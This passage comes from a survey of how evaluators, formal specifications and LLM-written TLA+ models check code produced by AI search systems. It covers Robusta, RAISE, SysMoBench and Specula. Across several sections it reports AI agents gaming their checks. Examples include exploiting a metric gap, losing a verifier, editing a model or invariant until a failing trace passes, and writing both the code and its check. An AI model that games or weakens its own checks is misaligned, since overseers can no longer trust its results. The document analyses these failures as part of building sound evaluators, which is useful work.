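Engineers have used such worst cases to design better algorithms by hand. Karimi and colleagues tried to automate this with Robusta, a system in which an LLM designs heuristics with the help of MetaOpt. They compared it with FunSearch, which also uses an LLM to evolve programs but scores them on random inputs.

The researchers started from Microsoft's routing method on a network with 20 nodes and 30 links. MetaOpt and a related tool found five regions of the input space where the method did badly. For each region, the system compared the method's decisions with the optimal ones, used an LLM to suggest improvements, and evolved a separate heuristic. Each heuristic had to run within 120 seconds, the original method's running time on this network. They repeated each experiment 20 times and tested the results on 1,500 difficult inputs that the LLM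 hadn't seen.

| | Robusta | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap from the optimum, as a share of the original method's | 0.5% | 14% |
| Average gap, as a share of the original method's | 0.01% | 2.07% |
| Running time compared with the original method | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The largest gap was 28 times smaller with Robusta. This is a strong result for one routing problem, but the inputs were worst cases for the original method. MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each heuristic it analyses, and the LLMs couldn't supply one for the code they wrote, so the researchers reused the first set of worst cases throughout the search. The new heuristics may have different weaknesses, which this test wouldn't find.

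The gain also came from several changes at once. Robusta produces several specialised heuristics, so an operator must choose one for the current traffic or run them all and keep the best answer. In a separate test of a single search step, the LLM did better when given short suggestions than when given the difficult inputs and explanations themselves, which made the prompt much longer.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, avoid the need for a mathematical model by searching for difficult inputs with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Every five generations, RAISE takes the best heuristic so far and looks for an input that it handles badly. The new input must stay within a distance *ε* of the training inputs. It then joins the scoring set, and RAISE rescores all the stored heuristics. The goal is

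max<sub>*h*</sub> min<sub>*s*</sub> score(*h*, *s*)

over heuristics *h* and inputs *s* within that distance. In other words, the best heuristic is the one with the best worst-case score. In practice RAISE ranks heuristics by their average score on the inputs it has collected, because a single extreme input could otherwise dominate the search.

The main test was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program has to fit them into as few bins as possible. GPT-5-mini wrote the heuristics, and RAISE trained on five sets of items. The table gives the percentage of wasted bins on new sets of 5,000 items whose sizes followed different distributions.

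| Method | Average over five distributions | Exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Best Fit, a classic hand-written rule | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| EoH, an LLM search without difficult inputs | 4.78 | 5.30 |
| EoH-S, trained on 128 varied sets | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| RAISE, *ε* = 0.002 | 1.67 | 0.31 |
| RAISE, *ε* = 0.005 | 2.02 | 0.27 |

The EoH result is good evidence of brittleness, since a search that scored programs on one kind of workload produced one that did far worse than a simple rule on others. But the paper's claim that earlier methods degrade "by up to 19×" is misleading. The 19× compares EoH's waste with RAISE's on the exponential distribution, and doesn't measure how much worse EoH got when the distribution changed. EoH also wastes about 18 times as much as Best Fit in that test.

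RAISE improved on Best Fit for larger problems, but Best Fit was better in three of the four tests with 1,000 items. In job scheduling and vehicle routing, RAISE's advantage over other LLM searches was small, and EoH was slightly better in one of the routing tests.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Averaged over all problem sizes, waste was 1.95% with the full system and 3.60% without the search for difficult inputs. When they kept the search but skipped the step that pulls new inputs back towards the training set, waste rose to 5.96%, so using badly chosen worst cases was worse than using none. The researchers think the search focused too much on extreme inputs and too little on typical ones. But another version without the distance check wasted only 2.01%, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

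Both studies found more robust heuristics when the search included difficult inputs, but neither proved a bound on the final programs. Robusta's average result improved along with its worst one, so greater robustness doesn't always reduce average performance.

### Choosing between a model and a simulator

The tools differ in how much behaviour they cover, how closely they match the real system and how long they take. The times for the Markov chain, simulation, emulation and stress test come from Isaacs and colleagues.

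| Method | Coverage | Fidelity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | All the model's states, including rare ones | Low, because timers and retries become probabilities | Seconds |
| Solver search | All inputs within stated limits, if it finishes | Depends on the mathematical model of the algorithm | Often too slow to run on every candidate |
| Simulation | One run at a time | Medium, with explicit queues, timeouts and retries | Minutes |
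| Emulation | One run at a time | High, but without the service's own work | Hours |
| Stress test | One run at a time | The real system | Hours or more |

Results from the fast tools can show where the slow ones are worth running, as in a cascade of evaluators. Isaacs and colleagues report that a few dozen simulations can test the predictions from many thousands of Markov chain analyses. They also report that service operators find the stress test by far the most credible, and that the other results have little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

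Like the TLA+ model of a protocol, a performance model has to change with the candidate's code. If the LLM changes only a timeout or a queue limit, the evaluator can change the same number in the Markov chain. But if the LLM rewrites the code that processes requests, someone has to measure the processing times again.

Some tools combine the two approaches. Caesar's *From Prediction to Proof* describes a model checker for networks that runs real software for the parts that are hard to model. The checker explores the possible orders of events and sends actual packets to the software to see how it responds. To try a different order, it resets the software and replays the earlier events. This gives it better coverage than ordinary emulation, but running real software can introduce timing errors. If the checker counts a packet as dropped when no reply arrives in time, it can report a false violation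 under heavy load.

### What bounds and probabilities leave open

A service can meet a percentile target despite a complete outage. If traffic is steady, it can reply on time to 99% of the day's requests and still fail for 14 minutes without a break. Slow replies may also affect users more than 1% of the time. A web page that depends on 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of including at least one from the slowest 1%. The 99% figure also holds only for the stated mix of requests.

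A low probability of failure is also not a guarantee. If a service has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a metastable failure in any hour, a company with 10,000 such services should expect a failure about every 100 hours. The recovery time a Markov chain predicts is an average, so individual recoveries can take much longer.

As with any bounded check, a solver search's result for a small network may not hold for a large one. When Karimi and colleagues tried heuristics from their smaller network on one with 196 nodes, the largest gap from the optimum fell from 46% with the original method to 27% with the new heuristics. More than half of the original gap remained, whereas almost none did on the small network, where they measured it on a fixed set of inputs.

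## Whether the requirements can be known in advance

A recovery target or a traffic rule can guide a search only if somebody has thought of it. Charapko saw this as a problem for his own proposal. His objection has two premises and a conclusion:

- A complete evaluator needs every property and constraint that matters.
- Designers don't know all of them beforehand.
- Therefore no evaluator is complete.

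The worry is older than LLMs. Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, called writing specifications arguably the biggest bottleneck in applying formal methods to autonomous systems such as aircraft. But even if both premises are true, they show only that an evaluator is incomplete when the search begins. People could improve it later, and it could be worth having even while incomplete.

### Unknown, unwritten and disputed requirements

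The premise about evaluators is almost true by definition if "complete" means accepting exactly the candidates that people would accept. The exception is a search like Ye and colleagues', which uses the old function as the specification. This covers every property of the results, including any nobody had thought of, but it works only if people want the old behaviour.

In the December experiments by Cheng and colleagues, most of the missing rules were known but unwritten. Before the zero-weight exploit, for example, anyone who understood mixture-of-experts models already knew that every expert needs a copy. It was also obvious that a program for copying data should copy all of it. These exploits are therefore weak evidence that requirements can't be known in advance. They more strongly suggest that people forget to write down what seems obvious, a problem that careful review could partly fix.

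Other constraints are unknown because they arise only when components interact. A client that resends a request after one second and a server that handles requests in order can each meet its specification, yet together keep an overload going. Engineers can know that the system must recover and still find it hard to foresee what that requires of retries. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, argues that engineers need descriptions of a system at several levels, partly to check that the combined components behave as intended. Congdon doubts that code describes a system well for this purpose.

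People can also disagree about a requirement, or a single designer may be unable to settle it. Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how to weigh balance against running time in the load balancer, and gave the two equal weight. In the table-reordering task, their score was 0.95*h* + 0.05/(1 + *t*), where *h* is the cache hit rate and *t* is the running time. If *t* is in seconds, a program that slows down from 9 seconds to 99 loses only 0.0045 points, so a rise of half a percentage point in the hit rate more than makes up for it. Users would disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable.

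Cheng and colleagues suggest that future frameworks could show researchers several solutions and infer their priorities from the ones they choose. Researchers then wouldn't have to invent weights, but their choices would reflect only the differences they notice, and two users may still choose differently.

### Why a formal specification can have the same gap

A proof covers more inputs than a test suite, but neither adds a property that nobody wrote.

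Suppose a model checker shows that a policy for running a job across several cloud regions always meets the deadline, whatever the pattern of spot availability. The law requires the customer's data to stay in one country, but the specification omits this requirement. A policy that moves the job abroad to use cheaper machines passes the check and gets a better score than a lawful one. The search would favour it just as it would favour a program that exploited a gap in a test suite.

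*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in machine learning. It distinguishes requirements, such as fairness or robustness, from specifications, which are measurable stand-ins for them. Specification overfitting occurs when a system improves on a specified measure but gets worse at the main task or on another specification. This differs from misalignment, where the main objective is faulty, and from underspecification, where developers fail to state a desired property. The team of LLM agents that lost its verifier in the December experiments comes close to specification overfitting, since it had fewer failures to count but a lower success rate.

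Roth and colleagues examined 74 heavily cited papers from 2018 to mid-2023. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve a specified measure, but only 48 papers examined the effect on other measures. Fifty-nine included no advice on how developers should use the measure. The survey shows that researchers often don't address specification overfitting, but it doesn't show how often such overfitting happens. It also covers machine-learning models rather than system code.

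Adding properties can also make a specification contradictory. Suppose that half of one group of borrowers and a fifth of another would repay a loan. A perfect predictor approves everyone who would repay, so it treats reliable borrowers in both groups alike, but it approves 50% of one group and 20% of the other. To approve equal shares, the lender would have to refuse some reliable borrowers or accept some unreliable ones. Roth and colleagues cite a proof that no method can satisfy three common fairness measures at once. An evaluator that required all three would reject every useful candidate, so someone would have to choose which measures to require.

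### Systems that have natural specifications

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that applies formal methods for clients, suggests that many requirements are unwritten because nobody can state them precisely. In its example, aliens demand a verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. This would be absurdly expensive but possible, because people know what a compiler should do and have already verified another one. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could say precisely what to verify.

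According to the essay, the most useful formal specifications often share five traits:

- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- People or tools can reason about them easily.
- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it.
- Designers and users agree that the system should match them.
- They change little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system cores) fit this description, and they are also the main successes of formal verification. Most other systems have too many partial specifications, which disagree with each other. Developers write manuals, slides, tests and comments, while users of an old system may treat whatever it does now as correct. Clients have given Galois anything from two slides to 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois engineers found that a system didn't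 match its specification, clients often replied that the difference didn't matter or that they had changed that part six months earlier.

The PDF format has an official standard and many implementations, but engineers at Galois couldn't produce a satisfactory formal specification of it after several years of work. People tend to blame the PDF reader when a document won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does so differently. In a large collection of PDFs, the engineers couldn't classify most files as clearly good or bad. Their specification neither matched how existing readers behaved nor defined how the engineers thought readers should behave.

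This evidence doesn't fully support the essay's title. Someone could write a strict PDF specification that rejected every irregular file, but many documents in use would then stop opening. PDF lacks a precise specification that its users would accept. Agreement on a specification seems to matter more than the type of program, because a PDF reader contains a parser, and parsers are among Galois' easy cases.

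In a discussion of Congdon's essay on the forum Hacker News (todsacerdoti, 2025), commenters compare file systems with products that have larger interfaces. One considers a file system easy to specify because, however it arranges data on the disk, it has to behave like a collection of long arrays of bytes. Another objects that the developers of FSCQ, a verified file system, spent significant time on specifications and proofs for only some of the standard operations.

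The first commenter replies that the difficulty comes from crash recovery, which exposes the file system's internal workings. Decades ago, the commenter worked on an operating-system project that used two invariants for this. The weaker one held at the end of every write, and the stronger one after a clean shutdown. Recovery had to take a disk that satisfied the weaker invariant and make it satisfy the stronger one. Specifying these invariants is harder than describing arrays of bytes, but they give recovery a definite goal.

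A word processor with many features has no such summary, because its specification has to cover how the features interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. For example, if one person comments on a paragraph and another then undoes the edit that created the paragraph, the comment could disappear, move elsewhere or block the undo. The designers may never have considered this case, and users may disagree about what should happen.

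Most of the programs in the ADRS experiments are more like the file system. A load balancer has a small interface, and four rules were enough to define a valid placement of experts. It is harder to list the loads, failures and operating habits that the program will meet, and the specification of recovery came from that work.

### The value of a partial specification

A specification can be useful without being complete. Galois gives the example of the borrow checker in Rust, a programming language whose compiler guarantees that safe code has no memory errors. The guarantee doesn't cover what the program is meant to do, but it excludes a whole class of failures without each developer having to write a specification. In the congestion-control task, it would have ruled out the C++ candidates that used entries after erasing them.

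Several commenters in the Hacker News discussion also find it easier to state what must never happen than to describe everything a program should do. One checks C programs against a model of a machine that crashes on any unsafe memory access, so a single rule covers many faults.

A partial specification gives less protection in an automated search than it might elsewhere, because the search can produce code that meets the specification but fails in ways it doesn't cover. For example, a specification that requires only memory safety would accept a scheduler that misses every deadline. The value of a partial specification depends on how serious the failures it rules out are, and on whether people continue to check for the others.

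Writing a specification can also reveal missing requirements. Galois calls it a cliché that writing one uncovers most of a system's bugs. When its engineers asked clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the clients often said they hadn't thought about it. An informal document can leave such a question open, but a formal model must either allow the behaviour or forbid it.

One commenter deliberately writes false properties to make a model checker produce examples. In the leader election, a designer could claim that no server ever becomes leader. The checker would return a run in which one does, and the designer could look through it for anything surprising. If the checker returned no run, the model would have no way to elect a leader.

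Another commenter points out that a property missing from a specification often causes trouble when a second proof needs it. For example, if the specification of a sorting program doesn't require it to keep every item, nobody can prove that a binary search of its output will find an item from the original list. The failed proof exposes the omission, but only if another part of the system relies on the missing property and somebody tries to prove that part correct.

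These methods still need a person who can recognise a problem. Congdon warns that reviewing an AI-written specification is of little use if the reviewer doesn't know the proof system well enough to find holes in the specification.

### When to stop adding properties

A specification should improve if each counterexample or incident adds a property to it, but it isn't obvious when to stop adding them. One Hacker News commenter argues that nobody can know whether a specification is complete, even for sorting. Someone who has required the output to be sorted and to contain the same items as the input may still wonder what else is missing.

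If the author can prove that a sorting specification allows at most one output for each input, the specification can't be missing any property of the output, although it could still require the wrong output. The proof succeeds for a list of numbers but fails for customer records sorted by surname, because two customers called Smith can appear in either order. The author then has to decide whether their order matters. Running time and memory use need separate requirements.

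Most system tasks have many acceptable answers, so this test doesn't apply. A team could instead inspect a random sample of the candidates that pass and stop when it finds nothing wrong. If it objects to none of 300 candidates, it can be 95% confident that it would object to fewer than about 1% of all passing candidates.

This figure doesn't apply to a stronger search, which may find high-scoring loopholes that a random sample would miss. In Meng and colleagues' table-reordering experiment, gaming the metric went from rare to common when agents could submit more versions. An evaluator that seemed finished after the smaller search would have needed more work after the larger one.

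The environment can also change. *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, lists sources of incidents that it describes as unavoidable, including overload, network failures, security measures that shut out legitimate users, migrations, and new subsystems that engineers add for reliability. This is one practitioner's judgement, but the last item shows why an incident can add requirements, since the repair may introduce new ways to fail. A specification can therefore stop needing new properties while the interface, environment and strength of search stay fixed, but a change in any of them is a reason to look for missing properties again.

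### Learning the requirements by doing the work

Charapko and Demirbas think that people discover hidden constraints by doing the work themselves. In his review of *Barbarians at the Gate*, Demirbas suggests that tedious work keeps a problem in a researcher's mind. A researcher may notice a better abstraction while writing similar code for the fifth time, or realise while running measurements that they are worthless.

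His example of a worthless measurement is a test that uses closed-loop clients, which wait for a reply before sending another request, when it should use open-loop clients, which keep sending without waiting. In the earlier retry example, 1,800 requests and retries built up during the two-second pause. With 100 closed-loop clients that wait for a reply or a timeout, at most a few hundred would build up, and the server would clear them in a fraction of a second. An evaluator with this flaw would miss the lasting overload, and nothing would prompt the search to check the evaluator.

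Demirbas accepts that LLMs can help with small, well-defined tasks and that faster prototyping may lead to insights. But he expects people to think less if evaluation takes no effort. He also doubts that people can supervise many automated projects at once, and says his worst time as an adviser was when he managed six or seven PhD students.

SIGOPS's *Slow Software*, a 2026 essay by a systems researcher, applies a similar argument to critical infrastructure. Hardware, slow deployment and basic programming tools once made important systems slow to build, which gave engineers time to consider their decisions. AI and cloud computing have removed much of this delay, so the essay proposes artificial barriers for software whose failure would take down many other services. Prototypes and test tools could still be built quickly.

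The main example is a storage system with complicated, badly documented rules about when one program sees another's changes. An AI model may break an assumption about these rules without the programmer noticing. But some of the storage system's developers probably know the rules, so the requirement is known but hasn't been written down properly. The example supports better documentation at least as much as slower development.

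The essay also claims that AI coding has led to more frequent failures, but it gives no failure rates. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* observes that LLM coding doesn't yet seem to have improved reliability as much as productivity. It mentions an outage at Anthropic that left Claude Code below 99% availability over 60 days, and repeated problems at GitHub. It treats only one of these cases as directly related to LLMs, and a few outages can't show whether faster development caused them.

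Cheng and colleagues expect automation to help people formulate problems by freeing them from implementing and debugging solutions. They have some evidence that people can also learn from the search itself. Ideas from AI-generated programs for repairing faulty network measurements helped researchers design a better algorithm by hand. The zero-weight exploit also exposed a missing rule, so reading failed candidates can be another form of hands-on work.

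The survey in *Barbarians at the Gate*, which covered PhD students at one US university, suggests how much time automation might free, but not what the students learned while designing and evaluating algorithms. If they discovered constraints during that work, automating it could prevent those discoveries. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure the effort people spent specifying the problems, which they found hard to do consistently, so their experiments can't show whether formulation became easier or better.

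Brooker agrees that choosing and formulating problems matters more than optimising solutions, but he thinks this is already the bottleneck in much academic systems research, where many researchers are cut off from the problems users face. He also thinks that imagining a better future system takes more experience, insight and taste than improving a score. Extra time doesn't automatically supply these, and researchers could use it to run more searches. Brooker thinks the field could have its best decade ever if it handles the change well, but if not, he fears "100x more papers and 10x less insight". Demirbas bets on the worse outcome. *Slow Software* says that poorly considered submissions are already flooding conferences because prototypes have become so easy to build, which leaves the hard thinking to reviewers.

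These predictions rest mostly on personal experience. A direct test would give two groups the same problem and compare the requirements each group discovered. One group would build and measure a solution by hand, while the other would direct a search. Neither Demirbas nor Cheng and colleagues report such a comparison.

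## Whether the model matches the system, and whether AI can write it

An evaluator that cannot check the code itself by proof depends on a model, and somebody has to write that model and show that it matches the code.

### Two ways for a model to be wrong

Engineers call the agreement between a model and the real system conformance. Let *S* be the set of runs the system can produce, described at the model's level of detail, and let *M* be the set of runs the model allows. Full conformance has two parts:

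- *S* ⊆ *M*: the model allows everything the system does.
- *M* ⊆ *S*: the model allows nothing that the system never does.

In the leader election, suppose the code keeps server C's vote only in memory, but in the model C saves it to disk. The model lacks the run in which C restarts and votes again, so the checker passes code that can elect two leaders. Now suppose the code saves the vote to disk, but in the model C loses it on restart. The checker finds a two-leader run that the code could never produce, and the evaluator rejects a correct candidate.

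A missing run is usually the more dangerous error because it can lead to a false pass, which gives nobody a reason to investigate. If a model allows everything the code can do and never has two leaders, the code can't have two leaders either. Engineers therefore often keep a model simple by letting it allow somewhat more than the system does, and accept some false counterexamples.

A model that matched the original system can also stop matching once a search has rewritten the code. MongoDB shows the kind of change to expect. Its replication follows Raft, a protocol that keeps the same log of operations on several servers. Raft treats an operation as committed only once most servers have stored it durably. As Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *Specula*, operators can configure MongoDB to report an operation as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which makes writes faster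 but gives up the guarantee of durability. (Qian Cheng, the first author, is not the Cheng of the ADRS experiments.)

MongoDB's developers made that choice deliberately, but a search for faster writes could make the same change without anyone deciding on it. If the model still included the disk write, the evaluator would pass the new code. The evaluator therefore has to check conformance again for any candidate it might accept.

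### Comparing the model with recorded runs

The usual way to check a model against recorded runs is called trace validation. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (2026), an article by the team behind Specula, describes a version that works as follows:

1. Add logging statements to the code, so that each important action records its name and the values of the variables that the model also tracks.
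2. Run the system and collect the log.
3. Cut the log into windows, each containing the state before an action, the action itself and the state after it.
4. Give each window to TLC, the TLA+ model checker, which tests whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second.

The result is a pass rate for each action, which shows where the model is wrong. Other versions check the whole run against the model and report where the two stop matching. If the log records every variable in the model and all the windows pass, the whole run is possible in the model too, because the state after one action is the state before the next.

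An LLM's model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs, failed this check in two places. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader in numbered rounds, and each server keeps a table of the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's model put the votes in a set instead, so a new vote didn't replace the old one. Suppose server P votes for X and then, in the next round, for Y:

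| | Votes stored from P |
|---|---|
| Before the new vote arrives | X |
| Afterwards, in the real system | Y |
| Afterwards, in the model | X and Y |

The model can't reach the recorded state, so the window fails. The error matters because stored votes decide the election. In a group of five servers, a candidate needs three votes for a majority. If P switches its vote from X to Y while Q and R vote for X, X has two votes in the real system. A model that counted every stored vote would give X three, and could elect X without a majority.

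The other error made the model too restrictive. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later round, it advances its own round number and then processes the message. Claude's model merged these steps into one condition, which allowed the server to act only if the message's round was no later than its own. A server in round 1 could therefore never process a message from round 2, although real elections routinely require this. TLC would never explore the states that follow such a message, so it would miss any fault in them.

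SIGOPS attributes both errors to textbook patterns the LLM learned in training. When the team asked Claude for a model of the Raft code in Etcd, another coordination service, Claude produced the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little about Etcd in it.

Models written by people have gaps too. Kuppe's *Validating System Executions With The TLA+ Tools* describes Microsoft's CCF, a system that underlies some Azure services and uses a protocol based on Raft. Its engineers wrote the TLA+ specification after the code. When they checked recordings from about 15 of the implementation's ordinary tests against the specification, they found several errors in it. Some involved messages that carry no log entries or several at once, and others involved how real servers start up, join the group and retire.

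### What trace validation can miss

In one test of a lock from Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust, one of the model's actions had no windows because the program never used that kind of lock. The method reports such a gap but can't fill it. This is a bigger problem for rare events such as crashes, where engineers most need a model.

An execution log also leaves out details. The SIGOPS team represents a server's log of operations by its length and the term number of its last entry. Operation logs with the terms 1, 1, 3 and 1, 2, 3 then look identical, although Raft treats them differently when it checks the middle entry. The team relaxes such checks by hand, without a systematic rule. A model whose steps are accurate can also fail validation because they are broader than the steps in the execution log.

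Trace validation tests only whether the model allows what the system did, which is its most important limit. A useless model that lets any action lead to any state would pass every window.

An LLM that has to make a model pass may introduce errors into it. Qian Cheng and colleagues describe an agent repairing a model of the Raft code in Kudu, a data storage system. To make the model fit a recording, the agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever new entries arrived. The recording then passed, but in the repaired model a delayed message could delete an operation the servers had already committed. Specula caught this by checking the model against Raft's rule that servers must agree on every committed entry. The correct repair overwrites old entries only if they conflict with the new ones.

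Trace validation rejects a model that is too restrictive to allow the recorded runs, and the Raft rule rejects one that is permissive enough to break that rule. Even together, the two checks miss extra behaviour that breaks no written rule.

In an ADRS loop, the logging statements may also be in the code the LLM edits. A candidate could then log "vote saved" without saving anything, and every window would pass. The evaluator needs to protect those statements or record disk writes and messages from outside the program.

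### SysMoBench

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well LLMs model eleven real systems in TLA+. Four are locks and a ring buffer from Asterinas, with 186 to 615 lines of source code each. Another four are larger distributed protocols, with 2,159 to 5,360 lines each: Raft in Etcd and in Redis, ZooKeeper's leader election, and the CURP replication protocol. The last three are a queue, a lock server and a Raft-based store, all with code generated by the tool PGo.

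The benchmark scores each model in four phases:

| Phase | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the model is valid TLA+ | Full marks if the whole model passes, at most half if only its separate actions do |
| Runtime | Whether TLC can execute it | Share of the model's actions that TLC reaches without an error |
| Conformance | Whether it matches recorded runs | Share of the logged actions in the code that pass trace validation |
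| Invariants | Whether it satisfies the system's safety and liveness properties | Share of properties that hold in the states TLC explores |

The original tests used LLMs from mid-2025, which did well on the simplest lock. On Etcd, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance phase. Its Etcd model scored 8% for conformance when the LLM worked directly from the code and the task description, and 15% when an agent translated the code statement by statement.

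That second model satisfied 92% of the invariants, but the last score means little on its own because a model that does very little, like the bank that refuses every transfer, breaks few safety properties. Across the benchmark, the LLMs' models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties.

In March 2026, Demirbas wrote in a review of *SysMoBench* (2026) that the LLMs in the study already felt dated. The SysMoBench team reran the benchmark with 11 newer LLMs, and SIGOPS published the results in May. Most of the LLMs scored close to 100% on syntax, and runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%. Conformance scores averaged about 46%. Invariant scores averaged about 41%, ranging from 16% for the weakest LLM to 81% for Gemini 3.1. Most LLMs still did well on the simple locks. On the larger distributed systems, the models that ran mostly scored between 10% and 50% on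 conformance and invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25% overall on both Redis and CURP.

An average of 46% is far too low for a gate in a search. Real use would be harder in one respect, because each task here lists the actions to include and the details to leave out, so people have already made many of the modelling decisions. On the other hand, the LLMs in the rerun didn't have an agent that could run tests, read the results and keep repairing the model.

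### Specula's full scores

Specula is an agent that reads a system's code, documents, tests and bug reports, infers invariants, writes a TLA+ model and adds the logging needed for trace validation. It then alternates between trace validation and model checking, repairing the model after each failure. When the model checker, TLC, finds a violation, Specula writes a test to try to reproduce the same sequence of events in the real code.

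SIGOPS reported in May that Specula had full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's current tasks. The team that makes Specula also runs the benchmark, and Specula repairs its models until they pass checks very similar to the benchmark's own. A full score therefore shows that the repair process works, but is weaker evidence that the models are accurate in ways the benchmark doesn't test.

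In July, Qian Cheng and colleagues used the same scoring on five other systems, for which they wrote the invariants themselves. They compared Specula with Claude Code and also counted the bugs that each one found:

| Agent and LLM | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specula, Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% | 2 |
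| Claude Code with TLA+ tools, Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 51% | 17% | 0 |

The last column shows that an agent can score well and still find few bugs. With Sonnet 4.6, Specula scored 90% on conformance and on invariants but found only 10 of the 62 bugs. Part of the gap comes from the invariants and scenarios each agent chose to check. The researchers also say that the weaker results came from models that left out important behaviour. An evaluator that relied on such a model would accept a lot of faulty code.

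The bugs Specula found are better evidence for it than its scores, because people outside the team can check them. It found 249 in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and a runtime library of the GCC compiler, where one deadlock had gone unnoticed for at least five years. The team reported 89 of them to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 when the paper appeared. Model checking exposed 200 of the 249 bugs, and the agent noticed the others while reading the code or writing the model.

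The paper also reports that Specula had to repair its model for all 48 systems, its invariants for 36 and its logging for 33. Of the violations that it then tried to reproduce in the real code, 47.5% were real bugs, and it dismissed 48.8% because the model or the invariant was wrong. An evaluator that rejected a candidate at the first counterexample would therefore have been wrong about half the time, even with models that had passed trace validation.

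Specula also does little to address the gap in liveness checking. More than 99% of its invariants are safety properties, although it looks for deadlocks as well. This fits Wayne's experience that LLMs struggle to write good liveness properties.

### Other studies of AI-written specifications

Other results look worse, though several reflect the test as much as the LLMs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six LLMs to specify 164 small programming tasks in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification passed if an LLM could prove that it accepted every correct output in the tests but couldn't prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Pass rates ranged from 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro.

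The low scores partly reflect weak proving, since Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the proofs. When the researchers gave it specifications written by human experts, it could prove that the specification accepted all correct outputs for only 50 of the 164 tasks, compared with 46 for its own specifications. Far more than 30% of the experts' specifications were probably correct, so more of Gemini's may also have been correct than it could prove. However, 36 of Gemini's specifications weren't valid Rocq, and a stronger prover wouldn't have helped with those.

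LLMs have since become better at proving. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified mathematical proofs, four LLMs had reached 100% by 29 October. Repeating the study with one of them as the prover should measure the specifications more clearly, but an LLM that can prove a given statement may not be able to choose the right statement to prove.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on writing specifications from ordinary English descriptions. In the best results, 26.6% of runs produced valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed TLC. The first figure is far below the near-perfect syntax scores in the SysMoBench rerun, where the LLMs could work from the system's code.

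*Assistants, Not Architects* (Sahu, Bothra and colleagues, 2026), a study of networked systems, tested a different kind of specification. Gemini 3 Pro had to list what a component offers and requires, so that a solver could combine components into a working design. Its answers matched an expert's almost perfectly for five pieces of datacenter hardware. For 11 software systems, the paper gives a failure rate of 43%, though its table shows 20 wrong properties out of 45 (44%) and another 22 that the expert listed and Gemini missed.

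One mistake concerned a component that adds or removes copies of a program as demand changes. The component needs a system that manages containers. Gemini allowed only Kubernetes, although Knative also works and was mentioned in the prompt. An evaluator with that rule would reject valid designs. The study used one LLM and a small sample, and its lists of rules do not model how a system behaves. The contrast with hardware is still informative, because hardware properties usually appear in a data sheet, whereas software properties depend on conditions scattered across many documents.

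*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers published between 2022 and April 2026. Newcomb and Ochoa found that LLMs generally write valid syntax but often fail to capture the intended meaning, and that some researchers checked only whether the output compiled. They warn that most of the papers tested old LLMs such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newest models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, appeared in one paper each, so the conclusions may no longer hold.

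Only two of the review's 34 papers generate models from code, and both produce diagrams or descriptions of a program's structure, which TLC couldn't check. The review excluded preprints and searched mainly four publishers' libraries, so it missed the work on SysMoBench and Specula. It is a better guide to how researchers have tested LLMs than to what the best agents can do now.

### When AI writes both the code and the check

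Agents like Specula make it practical to generate a new model whenever a search changes the code. The AI would then write both the candidate and the test it has to pass. An LLM that wrongly allows a server to vote again after a restart could make the same mistake in both the code and the model, and leave out the property that forbids two leaders. The model would then match the code, and the check would pass.

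An AI can also change the requirement to fit the code. Wayne reports in Computer Things that when a model check failed because two processes had interfered with each other, an agent often proposed declaring the interference acceptable. In Specula's work on SONiC, an operating system for network switches, the agent assumed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC found four exceptions in turn, and the agent revised the invariant each time. The researchers consider all four exceptions legitimate; one, for example, was a handover between the gateways. But an agent could excuse a real fault in the same way.

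Specula's method of finding invariants would be risky inside a search for the same reason. About 87% of its invariants cite the system's code and comments as evidence, and only 20% cite documentation or published literature (an invariant can cite several sources). This is reasonable for an established system, because the code reflects years of decisions and bug fixes. For MongoDB, the agent saw in the revision history that commits no longer depended on the disk, and it adopted a weaker invariant to match. If an LLM had just made that change to get a better speed score, the agent would have accepted it by the same reasoning. In a search, the invariants should come from people or from the original system, and the AI shouldn't be able to change them.

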